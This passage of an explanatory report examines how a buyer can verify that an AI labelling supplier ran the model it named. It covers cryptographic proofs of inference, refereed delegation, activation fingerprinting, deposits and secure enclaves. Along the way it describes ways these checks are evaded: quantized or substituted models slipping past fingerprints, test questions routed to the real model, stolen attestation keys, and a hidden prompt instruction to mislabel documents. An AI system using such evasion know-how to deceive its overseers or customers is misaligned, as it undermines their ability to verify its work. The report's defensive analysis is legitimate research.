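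The buyer's instructions can also cause shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared programming failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification. If the buyer doesn't explain whether a receipt counts as an invoice, five different models may all guess the same way. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which two teams wrote separate specifications and compared them before anyone started programming. The buyer could ask two people to define the categories separately, then compare their definitions.

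**Giving agents different tools and information** is more promising because it can reveal a mistake that every reader of the document would make. One agent could read the text while another looked up the invoice number in the buyer's accounts. If the accounts had no such invoice, the buyer would have reason to doubt the label even if five language models agreed on it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. The drawback is that a checker with access to the accounts also learns private information about the buyer.

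People are another source of independent judgement. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on the sentences where nine models were worth 2.2. Having a person check a whole batch would cost more than a few cents, but a person could label 50 documents once, and the buyer could reuse those labels to test many panels. The buyer would mainly need to count how often the checkers are wrong together, because a panel of fairly accurate agents with different weaknesses can be better than one of excellent agents that all fail on the same documents.

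Even a perfectly independent panel could check only the labels, not which model produced them.

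## What does a cryptographic proof of computation establish?

A proof of computation lets the buyer check, without spending another $9 to repeat the work, that the supplier ran the named model. This is possible because some calculations take far less computation to check than to do.

### Checking a product without computing it

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, A and B, in the usual way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. Suppose the supplier sends a third matrix, C, and claims that it is the product. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of such claims:

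1. After receiving C, the buyer picks a list r of 4,096 random numbers.
2. The buyer multiplies B by r, which gives another list of 4,096 numbers, and then multiplies A by that list.
3. The buyer multiplies C by r.
4. If the results of steps 2 and 3 differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes 4,096² multiplications, or about 17 million. The buyer does this three times, so the whole test takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

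For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier sends 51 instead of 50. If the buyer picks r = (2, 3), step 2 gives (104, 236) and step 3 gives (104, 239), which exposes the error.

A wrong C passes only if the errors in each row, multiplied by the matching random numbers, add up to zero. For any wrong entry, whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of the number that multiplies it makes the row's errors cancel. If the buyer picks each number from p possible values, a wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/p. With two billion possible values, that is at most one in two billion. With only 0 and 1, the probability could be as high as one half, and the buyer would need 20 tests to bring it below one in a million. The supplier must not know r in advance, or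 it could choose errors that cancel.

This test alone is not enough to check a language model. The buyer would need every intermediate result and the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which the supplier may want to keep secret. Also, some of the model's steps are not multiplications.

### Building a proof for a whole model

Proof systems for language models solve these problems in roughly five steps.

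**The supplier commits to the weights** by publishing a fingerprint of them before the job. The fingerprint is built so that the supplier can reveal one value calculated from the weights, and prove that the value is right, without sending the weights themselves.

**The supplier writes the computation as equations over a finite field.** A finite field can be the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and results wrap around, so if p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2. Models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the software and the order of the additions, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The proof needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

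Wrapping makes cheating possible because an equation can hold in the field but be false in ordinary arithmetic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai that uses a p of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of the numbers in every equation so that nothing can wrap.

**The buyer checks the matrix products with sum-check.** Lund, Fortnow and colleagues published this method in 1992. It proves that a long list of numbers has a certain total. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 4 and 8, and the supplier claims that they add up to 20. The supplier has committed to them as the formula f(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y + 2xy, which gives the four numbers when x and y are 0 or 1. Leaving out the wrapping, the check works like this:

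1. The supplier adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + 4x.
2. The buyer checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 8 and 12, add up to 20. The buyer then picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 28.
3. The supplier sends f(5, y), which is 8 + 12y.
4. The buyer checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 8 and 20, add up to 28. The buyer then picks a random y, say 3, for which the formula gives 44.
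5. The supplier reveals f(5, 3) and proves that it matches the commitment. The buyer confirms that it is 44.

A supplier that claimed a total of 21 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 8 + 5x, which matches the true formula only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 33 instead of 28, so the supplier would have to send another false formula in step 3. In step 5 it would almost certainly end up with a value that did not match the commitment.

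Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion numbers need only 30 rounds, although four numbers are quicker to add directly. Each entry in the product of the two large matrices is a sum of 4,096 terms, so 12 rounds are enough to check a random combination of all the entries. The buyer needs only one value calculated from each matrix, not the matrices themselves.

If the random numbers come from a field of 2.1 billion elements, a false product could pass the check about once in 89 million attempts. A supplier with fast computers might keep trying until one passed, so Solberg's system draws its random numbers from a much larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements.

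**Lookup tables handle the other functions.** One common function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its table lists every allowed pair of input and output, such as (−2, 0) and (3, 3), and the supplier proves that every pair it used is in the table. A method called LogUp does this by turning each pair into a number a and choosing a random number X. It adds up 1/(X − a) for all the pairs the supplier used and checks that the total equals the same sum over the table, counting each entry as often as the supplier claims to have used it.

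Sums wrap around at p here too, so if the supplier used the same false pair exactly p times, its terms would add up to zero and the check would miss it. The 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg tested needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). His system therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, so that each has fewer than p.

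Large tables take a lot of computation, so developers sometimes alter the model to shrink them. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs to some functions by four, which keeps the table to 65,536 entries but slightly changes the results. The proof then applies to the altered model.

**The supplier compresses the result.** In the sum-check example, the buyer had to be present to choose random numbers. The supplier can instead derive them from a fingerprint of everything it has sent so far, which gives a certificate that anyone can check later. It can also merge the proofs for the model's many parts into one. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) does this by adding similar proofs together with random multipliers. Alternatively, the supplier can prove that a checking program accepted a large proof, and send only this second, smaller proof.

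### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers judge proof systems of this kind by three properties. **Completeness** means an honest supplier's proof always passes. **Soundness** means a cheating supplier has only a negligible chance of passing. **Zero knowledge** means the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers show the last property by constructing a program that can imitate a valid proof without knowing the secret weights. The buyer can learn no more from the real proof than from the imitation, which contains no secrets.

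Anthropic and several partners released a proof system called FlashProve in November 2026. Its completeness guarantee covers only a supplier that runs the exact whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's preferred words at every position. A supplier that ran the right model with standard software could therefore appear to be cheating.

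The whole-number version can also be less accurate. On a standard text, the version of Qwen2.5-32B in Solberg's system chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. But the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Soundness depends on the software as well as the mathematics, because a bug in the checking program could make it accept a false proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they also wrote a slow checking program in Lean, and it agreed with the fast one on every test proof. This is good evidence that the fast program works correctly, but it does not rule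 out bugs.

Some systems, including the one by Chen and colleagues, also depend on a secret number that a group generates jointly at the start. Anyone who learned the number could forge proofs, but nobody can recover it if at least one member was honest.

Some proofs of computation, including Solberg's, are not zero-knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. A supplier that proved 1,000 labels per job would reach that number after 20 jobs. He therefore recommends the current version for open models, whose weights anyone can download. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

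### How much does a proof cost?

Benno and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation. Specialised systems are much faster. Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, an early specialised system for large language models, in 2024. It could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The table compares zkLLM with later systems.

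| System | Developer | Model and input | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Academic | Llama-2-7B | GPU | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Academic | Llama-2-7B, 1 token | CPU server with 4 TB of memory | 2,646 s | 23 MB | 100 s |
| Jolt Atlas (2026) | ICME Labs | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Laptop | 38 s | Not given | Not given |
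| FlashProve (2026) | Anthropic and partners | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable (2026) | MoonMath.ai | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 93 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

The last three rows are companies' figures for their own products. The zkLLM row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a competing method. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran a later release of the zkLLM code on a different graphics card and measured 47.8 seconds per layer. At that rate, the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B would take about 25 minutes, four times the figure in the table. Comparisons between rows are even less reliable, because the models, inputs and hardware all differ.

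Even so, proof systems are clearly improving. *zkGPT*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that could prove GPT-2 inference in about 22 seconds on a CPU, though GPT-2 is very small by current standards. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as GPT-2, although the model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

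Even the fastest systems need dozens of times as much computing as the model itself. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but compares it with MoonMath.ai's own software for running the whole-number model, so the two ratios are not directly comparable. Much of the overhead comes from committing to the intermediate results and proving the lookups. The matrix products are not the main source, since sum-check adds little work to them.

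### Proving the $10 job

If the supplier's $9 is all GPU time, proving all 1,000 labels would cost about $650 at FlashProve's typical overhead, and $370 to $450 at Sable's.

Shorter documents would cost less to prove and to label. FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours to prove 1,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each, which would cost about $8, assuming a GPU price of $3 an hour. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or $64 for 1,000 of them. In both cases, running the model would cost a small fraction of $9, so proving would still cost dozens of times more than labelling.

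The proofs also burden the buyer. With FlashProve, 1,000 separate proofs would be a 19-gigabyte download and would take nearly six hours to check on a single CPU thread. FlashProve does suit the labelling job in one way, because its standard proof covers a single output token, which may be enough for a label such as "invoice".

The buyer could save money by asking for proofs for only a few documents, picked at random after the supplier has committed to all 1,000 labels. But a dishonest supplier could label everything with the cheap model and run the named model only on the documents the buyer picked. Its proofs would fail only where the two models disagreed. If they disagreed on 10% of the documents, 20 proofs would expose the supplier 88% of the time. Each proof would cost 41 to 94 times as much as labelling the document, so the 20 would cost $7 to $17, more than the supplier's $1 profit.

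A better design might make the supplier commit in advance to the exact scores that the model gave each possible label. The cheap model would almost never produce the same scores, so one proof would usually catch a supplier that had used it for every document. That proof would cost 37 to 85 cents, which would still take a large part of the profit. A supplier that cheated on only half the documents would also escape half the time.

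If the model's weights are public, the buyer could rerun the model on the 20 documents for 18 cents. Proofs are more useful when the weights are secret or when many people need to check the same result. ARIA considers this kind of cryptography "not practical yet for many applications" and suggests it for high-stakes uses where the computation is small or the users can tolerate the overhead. It regards secure hardware as already practical, but with weaker guarantees.

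### What the buyer still does not know

A valid proof establishes that the model with these committed weights, given this input, produced this output. It does not establish that:

- **The labels are right.** If the named model mistakes a contract for an invoice, the supplier can prove that it did so.
- **The model is good.** A supplier can prove the output of a badly trained model as easily as that of an excellent one.
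- **The input is genuine.** A forged invoice gives a valid proof, and so does a document with a hidden instruction to label everything "invoice". The buyer also has to check that the input in the proof is the document it sent, along with the agreed instructions and nothing else.
- **The agent acted on the output.** A supplier could prove that its model recommended a refund and then never pay it.

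The buyer also needs to know which model the commitment belongs to. If the model is open, anyone can compute the fingerprint from the published weights, as Solberg's system allows. If it is secret, the buyer depends on the developer or an auditor to say which model the fingerprint belongs to. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, warn that such a proof ties the output to the committed weights but does not show that the supplier did as much computing as the advertised model size suggests.

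The claim proved also varies between systems. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply the supplier has cut short as if it were complete, and that it does not check the random choices many chatbots make between likely words. Sable covers both. A validator that posts "100" to ERC-8004's validation registry after checking a proof should therefore also say what the proof covered.

### Proving a test score

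An auditor could learn more about the model's quality by testing it on documents with known labels. If the model is secret, customers normally have to trust the developer's reported score. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes that developers prove their scores. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on a public test set, and proves that those weights produced the outputs. Anyone can then confirm the score without seeing the weights.

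Suppose the labelling supplier proves that its model correctly labelled 1,840 of 2,000 public test documents, or 92%. At 37 to 85 cents per document, the proof would cost between $740 and $1,700. That is too much for one $10 job, but it is less than two cents per buyer if 100,000 buyers rely on the proof. The supplier would then have to show that it used the same committed model for each buyer's job, because otherwise it could pass the test with a good model and do the work with a cheap one.

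A cryptographic proof of a model's test score replaces the part of an audit in which somebody reruns the test and adds up the score. Somebody still has to choose suitable documents, check that the reference labels are right, and find out whether the answers were in the model's training data. The score is also a poor guide if the buyer's documents are unlike those in the test. A model that does well on typed American invoices may fail on handwritten Italian ones.

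### Claims about factories and finances

Some claims agents make in negotiations are about the physical world rather than a model's output. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is a British research centre that announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4m grant from ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. Its main example is a manufacturer's agent looking for a component supplier. One supplier's agent says the supplier's components meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The two companies have never dealt with each other, and the records behind these claims are confidential.

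Human auditors can check such records today, but CCTI describes them as too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It proposes combining attestations, which tie data to its source, with proofs that do not disclose the data. It hypothesizes that agents could then reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, could not.

Two earlier proposals show how this could work for carbon emissions. *Emission Impossible* (2025) notes that companies rely on unverified data because it would cost too much for a third party to verify every report in a supply chain. It proposes a chain of zero-knowledge proofs from energy suppliers through data centres to their customers. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) deals with a supplier that secretly departs from its certified method for calculating its footprint. The certifier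 would issue keys for one program, and the supplier would have to prove that this program produced the reported figure. Such programs can be far smaller than a language model, so these proofs should take much less computation.

Suppose an electricity meter at the component factory signs a reading of 40,000 kilowatt-hours. At 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 4 kg for each of the 2,000 components made. The supplier can prove that the figure is below 4.5 kg without revealing how much electricity it used or how many components it made. But if the meter reads 20% too low, the factory used 50,000 kilowatt-hours and the true figure is 5 kg. The claim is then false, even though the signature is genuine and the calculation is correct. Every company that uses the figure in its own proof will repeat the error.

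The proof would not reveal a second, unmetered power line either. Financial claims have the same weakness, because a supplier can prove that its ledger shows a profit even if the ledger omits a loan. The supplier's bank could help by signing the balances, but the supplier might also have borrowed from another bank.

An inspector would therefore still have to test the meter, seal it and look for other power lines. But as long as nobody tampers with the meter between inspections, one inspection a year could support thousands of proofs. Today an auditor might have to examine the records again for each new customer, so a supplier with many small customers could save a lot.

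## Can repeated computation or secure hardware replace the proof?

Proving all 1,000 labels would cost hundreds of dollars, while running the named model a second time costs $9. If the model's weights are public, the buyer can check the supplier more cheaply by having someone repeat some or all of the work. Secure hardware avoids the repetition, but the buyer has to trust the chip.

### Two suppliers and a weak referee

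Suppose the buyer gives the same job to two suppliers. If their results match, the buyer accepts them. If they differ, somebody has to find out who is wrong, and the obvious way is to run the whole job a third time. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs, lets a referee with very little computing power settle the dispute:

1. Each supplier can produce a fingerprint of its computer's complete state after any step of the job.
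2. The suppliers agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The referee asks both for their fingerprints at the halfway point.
3. If these match, the suppliers first disagreed in the second half. If not, they first disagreed in the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it finds a single step that both suppliers began in the same state and finished in different ones.
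5. The referee recomputes that step. At least one supplier got it wrong, and the referee can now see which.

As with sum-check, the halving means a billion-step job takes only 30 rounds. A cheating supplier cannot escape by inventing fingerprints. Its answers will still match the other supplier's at the start and differ at the end, so they must stop matching somewhere in between.

The buyer needs only one honest supplier, whereas a majority vote works only if most voters are honest. But if both suppliers secretly use the same cheap model, or one party poses as both, their labels match and no dispute starts.

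In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to neural networks. Most of them work for Gensyn, a company building a network for outsourced AI computation. In a dispute about training, Verde first finds the training step where the suppliers' results diverged, then the operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication. It compares fewer than 100 fingerprints at a time, so the suppliers send them all at once instead of repeatedly halving the search range.

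The referee then looks at both suppliers' records of the disputed operation. If they show different operations, it checks which one belongs to the agreed model. If the inputs differ, it traces them to their source. If only the outputs differ, it has to recompute the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

### Why honest computers disagree

Refereed delegation works only if two honest suppliers get exactly the same result. On AI chips they often don't, because floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

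Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. The order of addition can even change on a single chip, depending on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off.

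Verde includes a library called RepOps that always adds the numbers in a sum in the same order. The chip can still work in parallel where the order makes no difference, for example on separate entries of a matrix product. On an Nvidia A100 chip, RepOps added 58% to the running time of a Llama model with one billion parameters and 98% to that of a model with eight billion. At those rates, two suppliers would together spend $28 to $36 on the labelling job, compared with $9 for one supplier without RepOps. The true cost would probably be higher, because Arun and colleagues measured the overhead with 32-bit numbers and suppliers normally use 16 bits or fewer.

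RepOps is now part of REE, a Gensyn product. Gensyn reports that an April 2026 release cut the overhead by a factor of three and can run models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that each run produces a receipt listing the model, prompt, settings and output, which anyone can check by running the job again.

Whole-number arithmetic also avoids the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ARM and x86 processors, which normally need different code. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the checker instead imitates the rounding of the supplier's chip in software, which leaves the supplier's own software at full speed. The checker can use a different Nvidia chip but has to know exactly how the supplier ran the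 model.

A referee could instead accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets an allowed error for each operation in a model. A supplier posts a fingerprint of its result and a deposit, and gets paid unless somebody challenges the result before a deadline. After a challenge, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation. The referee then applies a worst-case rounding limit. If that is inconclusive, the referee asks a committee to compare the result with errors measured on real chips.

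The measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case ones. When Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's answer without exceeding the limits, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded against the worst-case limits and none against the measured ones. TAO added only 0.3% to the response time of an eight-billion-parameter model, again with 32-bit numbers. But checking against the measured limits requires a committee with an honest majority, which refereed delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. *EigenAI* (2026) therefore argues for exact results, which a verifier can check by testing whether two fingerprints match.

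### Recognising a model by its internal numbers

A buyer who only wants to know which model ran does not need an exact match. For every token, a language model's last layer produces numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding changes the small activations most, while the largest stay nearly the same from chip to chip.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest activations to identify the model. The supplier records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations, once for the input and then for every 32 tokens of output, and compresses each set into 258 bytes. The checker runs the named model on the finished text and compares the activations. It rejects the result if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in rough size, or if the others differ too much in their finer digits.

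At most 28 values differed in rough size when the supplier had used the right model, even with different chips and software, compared with at least 125 when it had used the wrong one. A hidden instruction in the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, changed the rough size of at least 67 values. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same data, which weakens the evidence.

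The method suits the labelling deal. A supplier can produce the right activations for a document only by running the named model on it, which costs as much as labelling it honestly. Suppose the supplier sends a 258-byte record for each of the 1,000 documents, about a quarter of a megabyte in total. The buyer then picks ten documents at random and reruns the model on them, which costs 9 cents. This check would catch a supplier that had cheated on half the batch 99.9% of the time. A supplier that had cheated on only 5% of the documents would go undetected 60% of the time, but would gain only 20 cents.

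The supplier has to send its records before it learns which documents the buyer will check. Otherwise, it could run the named model on only those documents. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) criticises an earlier method, SVIP, for leaving this loophole open, because the supplier calculates its evidence after serving the buyer.

### What gets past the check?

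TOPLOC is less reliable when the supplier uses the right model at lower precision. Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit results, and they expect slight changes to the weights or the prompt to be hard to detect.

Long answers allow another kind of fraud. A supplier can write the text with a small model, then have the named model read it once to produce the right activations. Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. This also helps honest checkers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, reports that TOPLOC checks were up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The difference in speed matters little when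 the answer is a one-word label, because nearly all the work of producing the label is reading the input.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the supplier chose each token. Language models normally use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and a computer calculates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the supplier and the checker use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. In tests, they did more than 98% of the time, and rounding explained most of the exceptions.

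For example, if the checker's calculation gives "invoice" a score of 7.2 and "contract" 7.1, and the supplier chose "contract", rounding could explain the gap. It probably couldn't explain a gap of 3. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit model almost perfectly, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. For one model on mixed hardware, the basic method could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the choices.

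Karvonen and colleagues also tested a compressed record of the activations and could detect 4-bit models from it after a few tokens. This method would suit the labelling job better, because two versions of a model will often give the same one-word label.

The checker needs the model's weights for all of these comparisons. If the weights are secret, an auditor could ask for cryptographic proofs of a small random sample of answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) proposes proving how far the provider's results are from a calculation without rounding. In its example, about 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests, even if each check recognises a false answer only 1% of the time. This is feasible for a provider with billions of requests, but not for a single $10 job. The method also works only if the provider cannot tell the auditor from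 an ordinary customer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove that a provider's normal calculations stay within set error limits, without revealing the weights.

### Can customers check without the supplier's help?

Providers deliver different versions of the same model, though not always on purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies offering the open model Kimi K2. On rough measures of tool use, some companies' versions matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found it.

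A customer can look for such differences by sending the same questions to the provider and a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers statistically. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, one test typically detected a change 77.4% of the time with about ten answers per question. Lower precision is harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests, and none could reliably recognise the 8-bit versions of two of the three models.

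*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the provider could also make the customer's task harder by using the cheap model for only some requests, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the real model. If the weights are secret and the customer has no trusted copy, these tests can only show whether the service has changed over time.

### How large a deposit?

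Checking every job would be wasteful, so a buyer might check only a share p of them and require a deposit D. Suppose cheating gains the supplier g if nobody checks. If somebody does, the supplier loses the deposit and gains nothing. Cheating does not pay if

pD ≥ (1 − p)g, or D ≥ g(1 − p)/p

In the labelling deal, g is $4. If the buyer checks 5% of jobs, the deposit must be at least $76. Checking 20% would reduce it to $16, and checking 1% would raise it to $396. The formula assumes that a supplier caught cheating still earns its honest profit of $1. If it loses the whole $10 payment as well, a $70 deposit is enough at the 5% checking rate.

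Imperfect checks require a larger deposit. If a check detects cheating only half the time, checking 5% of jobs deters cheating no better than checking 2.5% with perfect checks, and the required deposit rises to $156. Honest suppliers also lose money to false alarms. If one check in 100 wrongly fails an honest supplier, a supplier with a $76 deposit loses about 4 cents per job on average.

The deposit has to grow with the number of unfinished jobs. A supplier with 100 buyers and a single $76 deposit could gain $400 by cheating them all and lose only $76, so it would need to deposit $76 for each buyer, or $7,600. The interest is small, since borrowing $76 for a day at 10% a year costs about 2 cents. But an honest supplier without $7,600 could not take 100 jobs at once, so deposits, like entry fees, favour suppliers with money.

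### Who checks when nobody cheats?

The deposit works only if somebody does the checks. Suppose anyone may check a job, and whoever catches a cheat receives half of the $76 deposit. If each check costs 9 cents, checking is profitable only when more than about one job in 420 is fraudulent. If the deposit deters all cheating, checkers earn nothing and stop checking, so suppliers can then cheat safely. Blockchain developers call this the verifier's dilemma.

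Fraud would therefore tend to settle at the level at which checking just pays for itself. That level is about 0.2% of jobs if a check costs 9 cents, but it would be 24% if checkers had to repeat the whole job for $9. Cheaper checks reduce fraud even if they are no more accurate. Buyers face the same temptation to skip checks and rely on other buyers to do them.

One remedy is to pay checkers for every check, whether or not they find an error. A lazy checker could then approve everything and keep the fee, so the system also needs a way to detect skipped checks. It could plant errors, for instance by secretly using the cheap model for one job in 100. A checker that approved a planted error would lose a deposit of its own. Skipping a check saves 9 cents and has a 1% chance of being discovered, so a deposit of $9 is enough to make checking worthwhile.

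The planted jobs must look like real fraud, or checkers will learn to recognise them and ignore everything else. Someone must also secretly record in advance which errors are planted, so that a cheat cannot claim its fraud was a test. The buyer of a planted job still needs correct labels, which adds to the cost.

Checkers could also submit their own activations before they see the supplier's, since a checker that had not run the model could not guess them. However, a dishonest supplier could send its records to a friendly checker, so the system should choose checkers at random and hide their identities from the supplier.

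### A signature from the chip

Secure hardware can cover every job without anyone repeating the work. In the labelling deal, it would work roughly like this:

1. When the chip is made, the manufacturer gives it a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The supplier loads its labelling program into the protected area. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the code, called a measurement. The program checks the fingerprint of the model's weights.
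3. The buyer's agent sends a random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and a new public key whose secret half stays inside the protected area.
5. The buyer's agent checks the chip's signature, the manufacturer's certificate and whether the chip has the latest security updates. It also checks that the measurement belongs to the agreed program.
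6. The agent encrypts the documents with the new key. The program labels them inside the protected area and signs the results.

A large model needs this protection on both the processor and the graphics chip, and the buyer has to check both. The protection keeps the documents hidden from the supplier and the weights hidden from the buyer, which is an advantage over methods that require another party to repeat the work. The attestation does not show that the agreed program is free of bugs.

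Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022. On the labelling job, that would add $1.80, which is more than the supplier's profit but far less than the cost of a full proof. They also note that only certain Nvidia chips offer this protection for AI models, so suppliers that use other chips would have to replace them.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on secure hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a device inside the server. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail also broke the latest Intel and AMD protections on servers with the newer DDR5.

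TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they obtained such keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. They could also use the keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI models. A supplier with such a key could run the cheap model on an ordinary computer and send the buyer a valid attestation for the named model.

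An attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, control of the core of its operating system. Both would be hard for a stranger to get in a guarded data centre, but a supplier that owns its server already has them. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to CyberInsider, and the labelling supplier could recover that after about 250 fraudulent jobs.

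Intel and AMD published advisories, but both regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are designed to prevent. CyberInsider attributes the weakness to the way the processors encrypt memory, which a software update probably can't change. A manufacturer can stop accepting a stolen key only if it knows about the theft, and a careful thief will not reveal it.

Buyers could accept attestations only from machines in the data centres of well-known cloud companies. They would then depend on the cloud company as well as the chip maker, and would need evidence of where the machine is. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to servers around the world, but it fails if someone has copied the chip's key to another machine. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes recognising each graphics chip by small physical differences.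 This method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

### Choosing a method

If the model is open, checking the activations for ten random documents is probably the best choice for the labelling deal. If the model is secret, the buyer has to pay for proofs or trust secure hardware. Trusting the hardware is reasonable when a reputable cloud company runs the server, but much less so when an unknown supplier keeps it in an office.

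| Method | Added cost on the $10 job | Delay | Privacy | Whom the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of every label | About $370 to $650 | Hours | Can hide the weights; the supplier sees the documents | The developers of the proof software, and whoever says which model the commitment belongs to |
| Two suppliers and a referee | About $19 to $27 at Verde's 2025 overheads | Little if both run at once; longer in a dispute | Both suppliers see the documents and the weights | At least one of the two suppliers |
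| Statistical check of ten documents | About 9 cents | Minutes | The checker needs the weights and the ten documents | The checker, unless the buyer does the check, and whoever set the error limits |
| Secure hardware | About $1.80 | Very little | Hides the documents from the supplier and the weights from the buyer | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the server |

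## Can one AI agent audit another?

Knowing which model produced the labels does not tell the buyer whether they are right, and a person might need days to read 1,000 documents and find out. A verifier agent could do it in minutes. How far the buyer can rely on the result depends on what the verifier has to check:

- **A finished product.** The verifier compares the labels with the documents and reports any mistakes.
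- **A record of actions.** The verifier reads a log of what the supplier's agent did, for example to see whether it passed the documents to another company.
- **A model.** The verifier questions the model to find hidden faults, such as a tendency to misfile one company's invoices.

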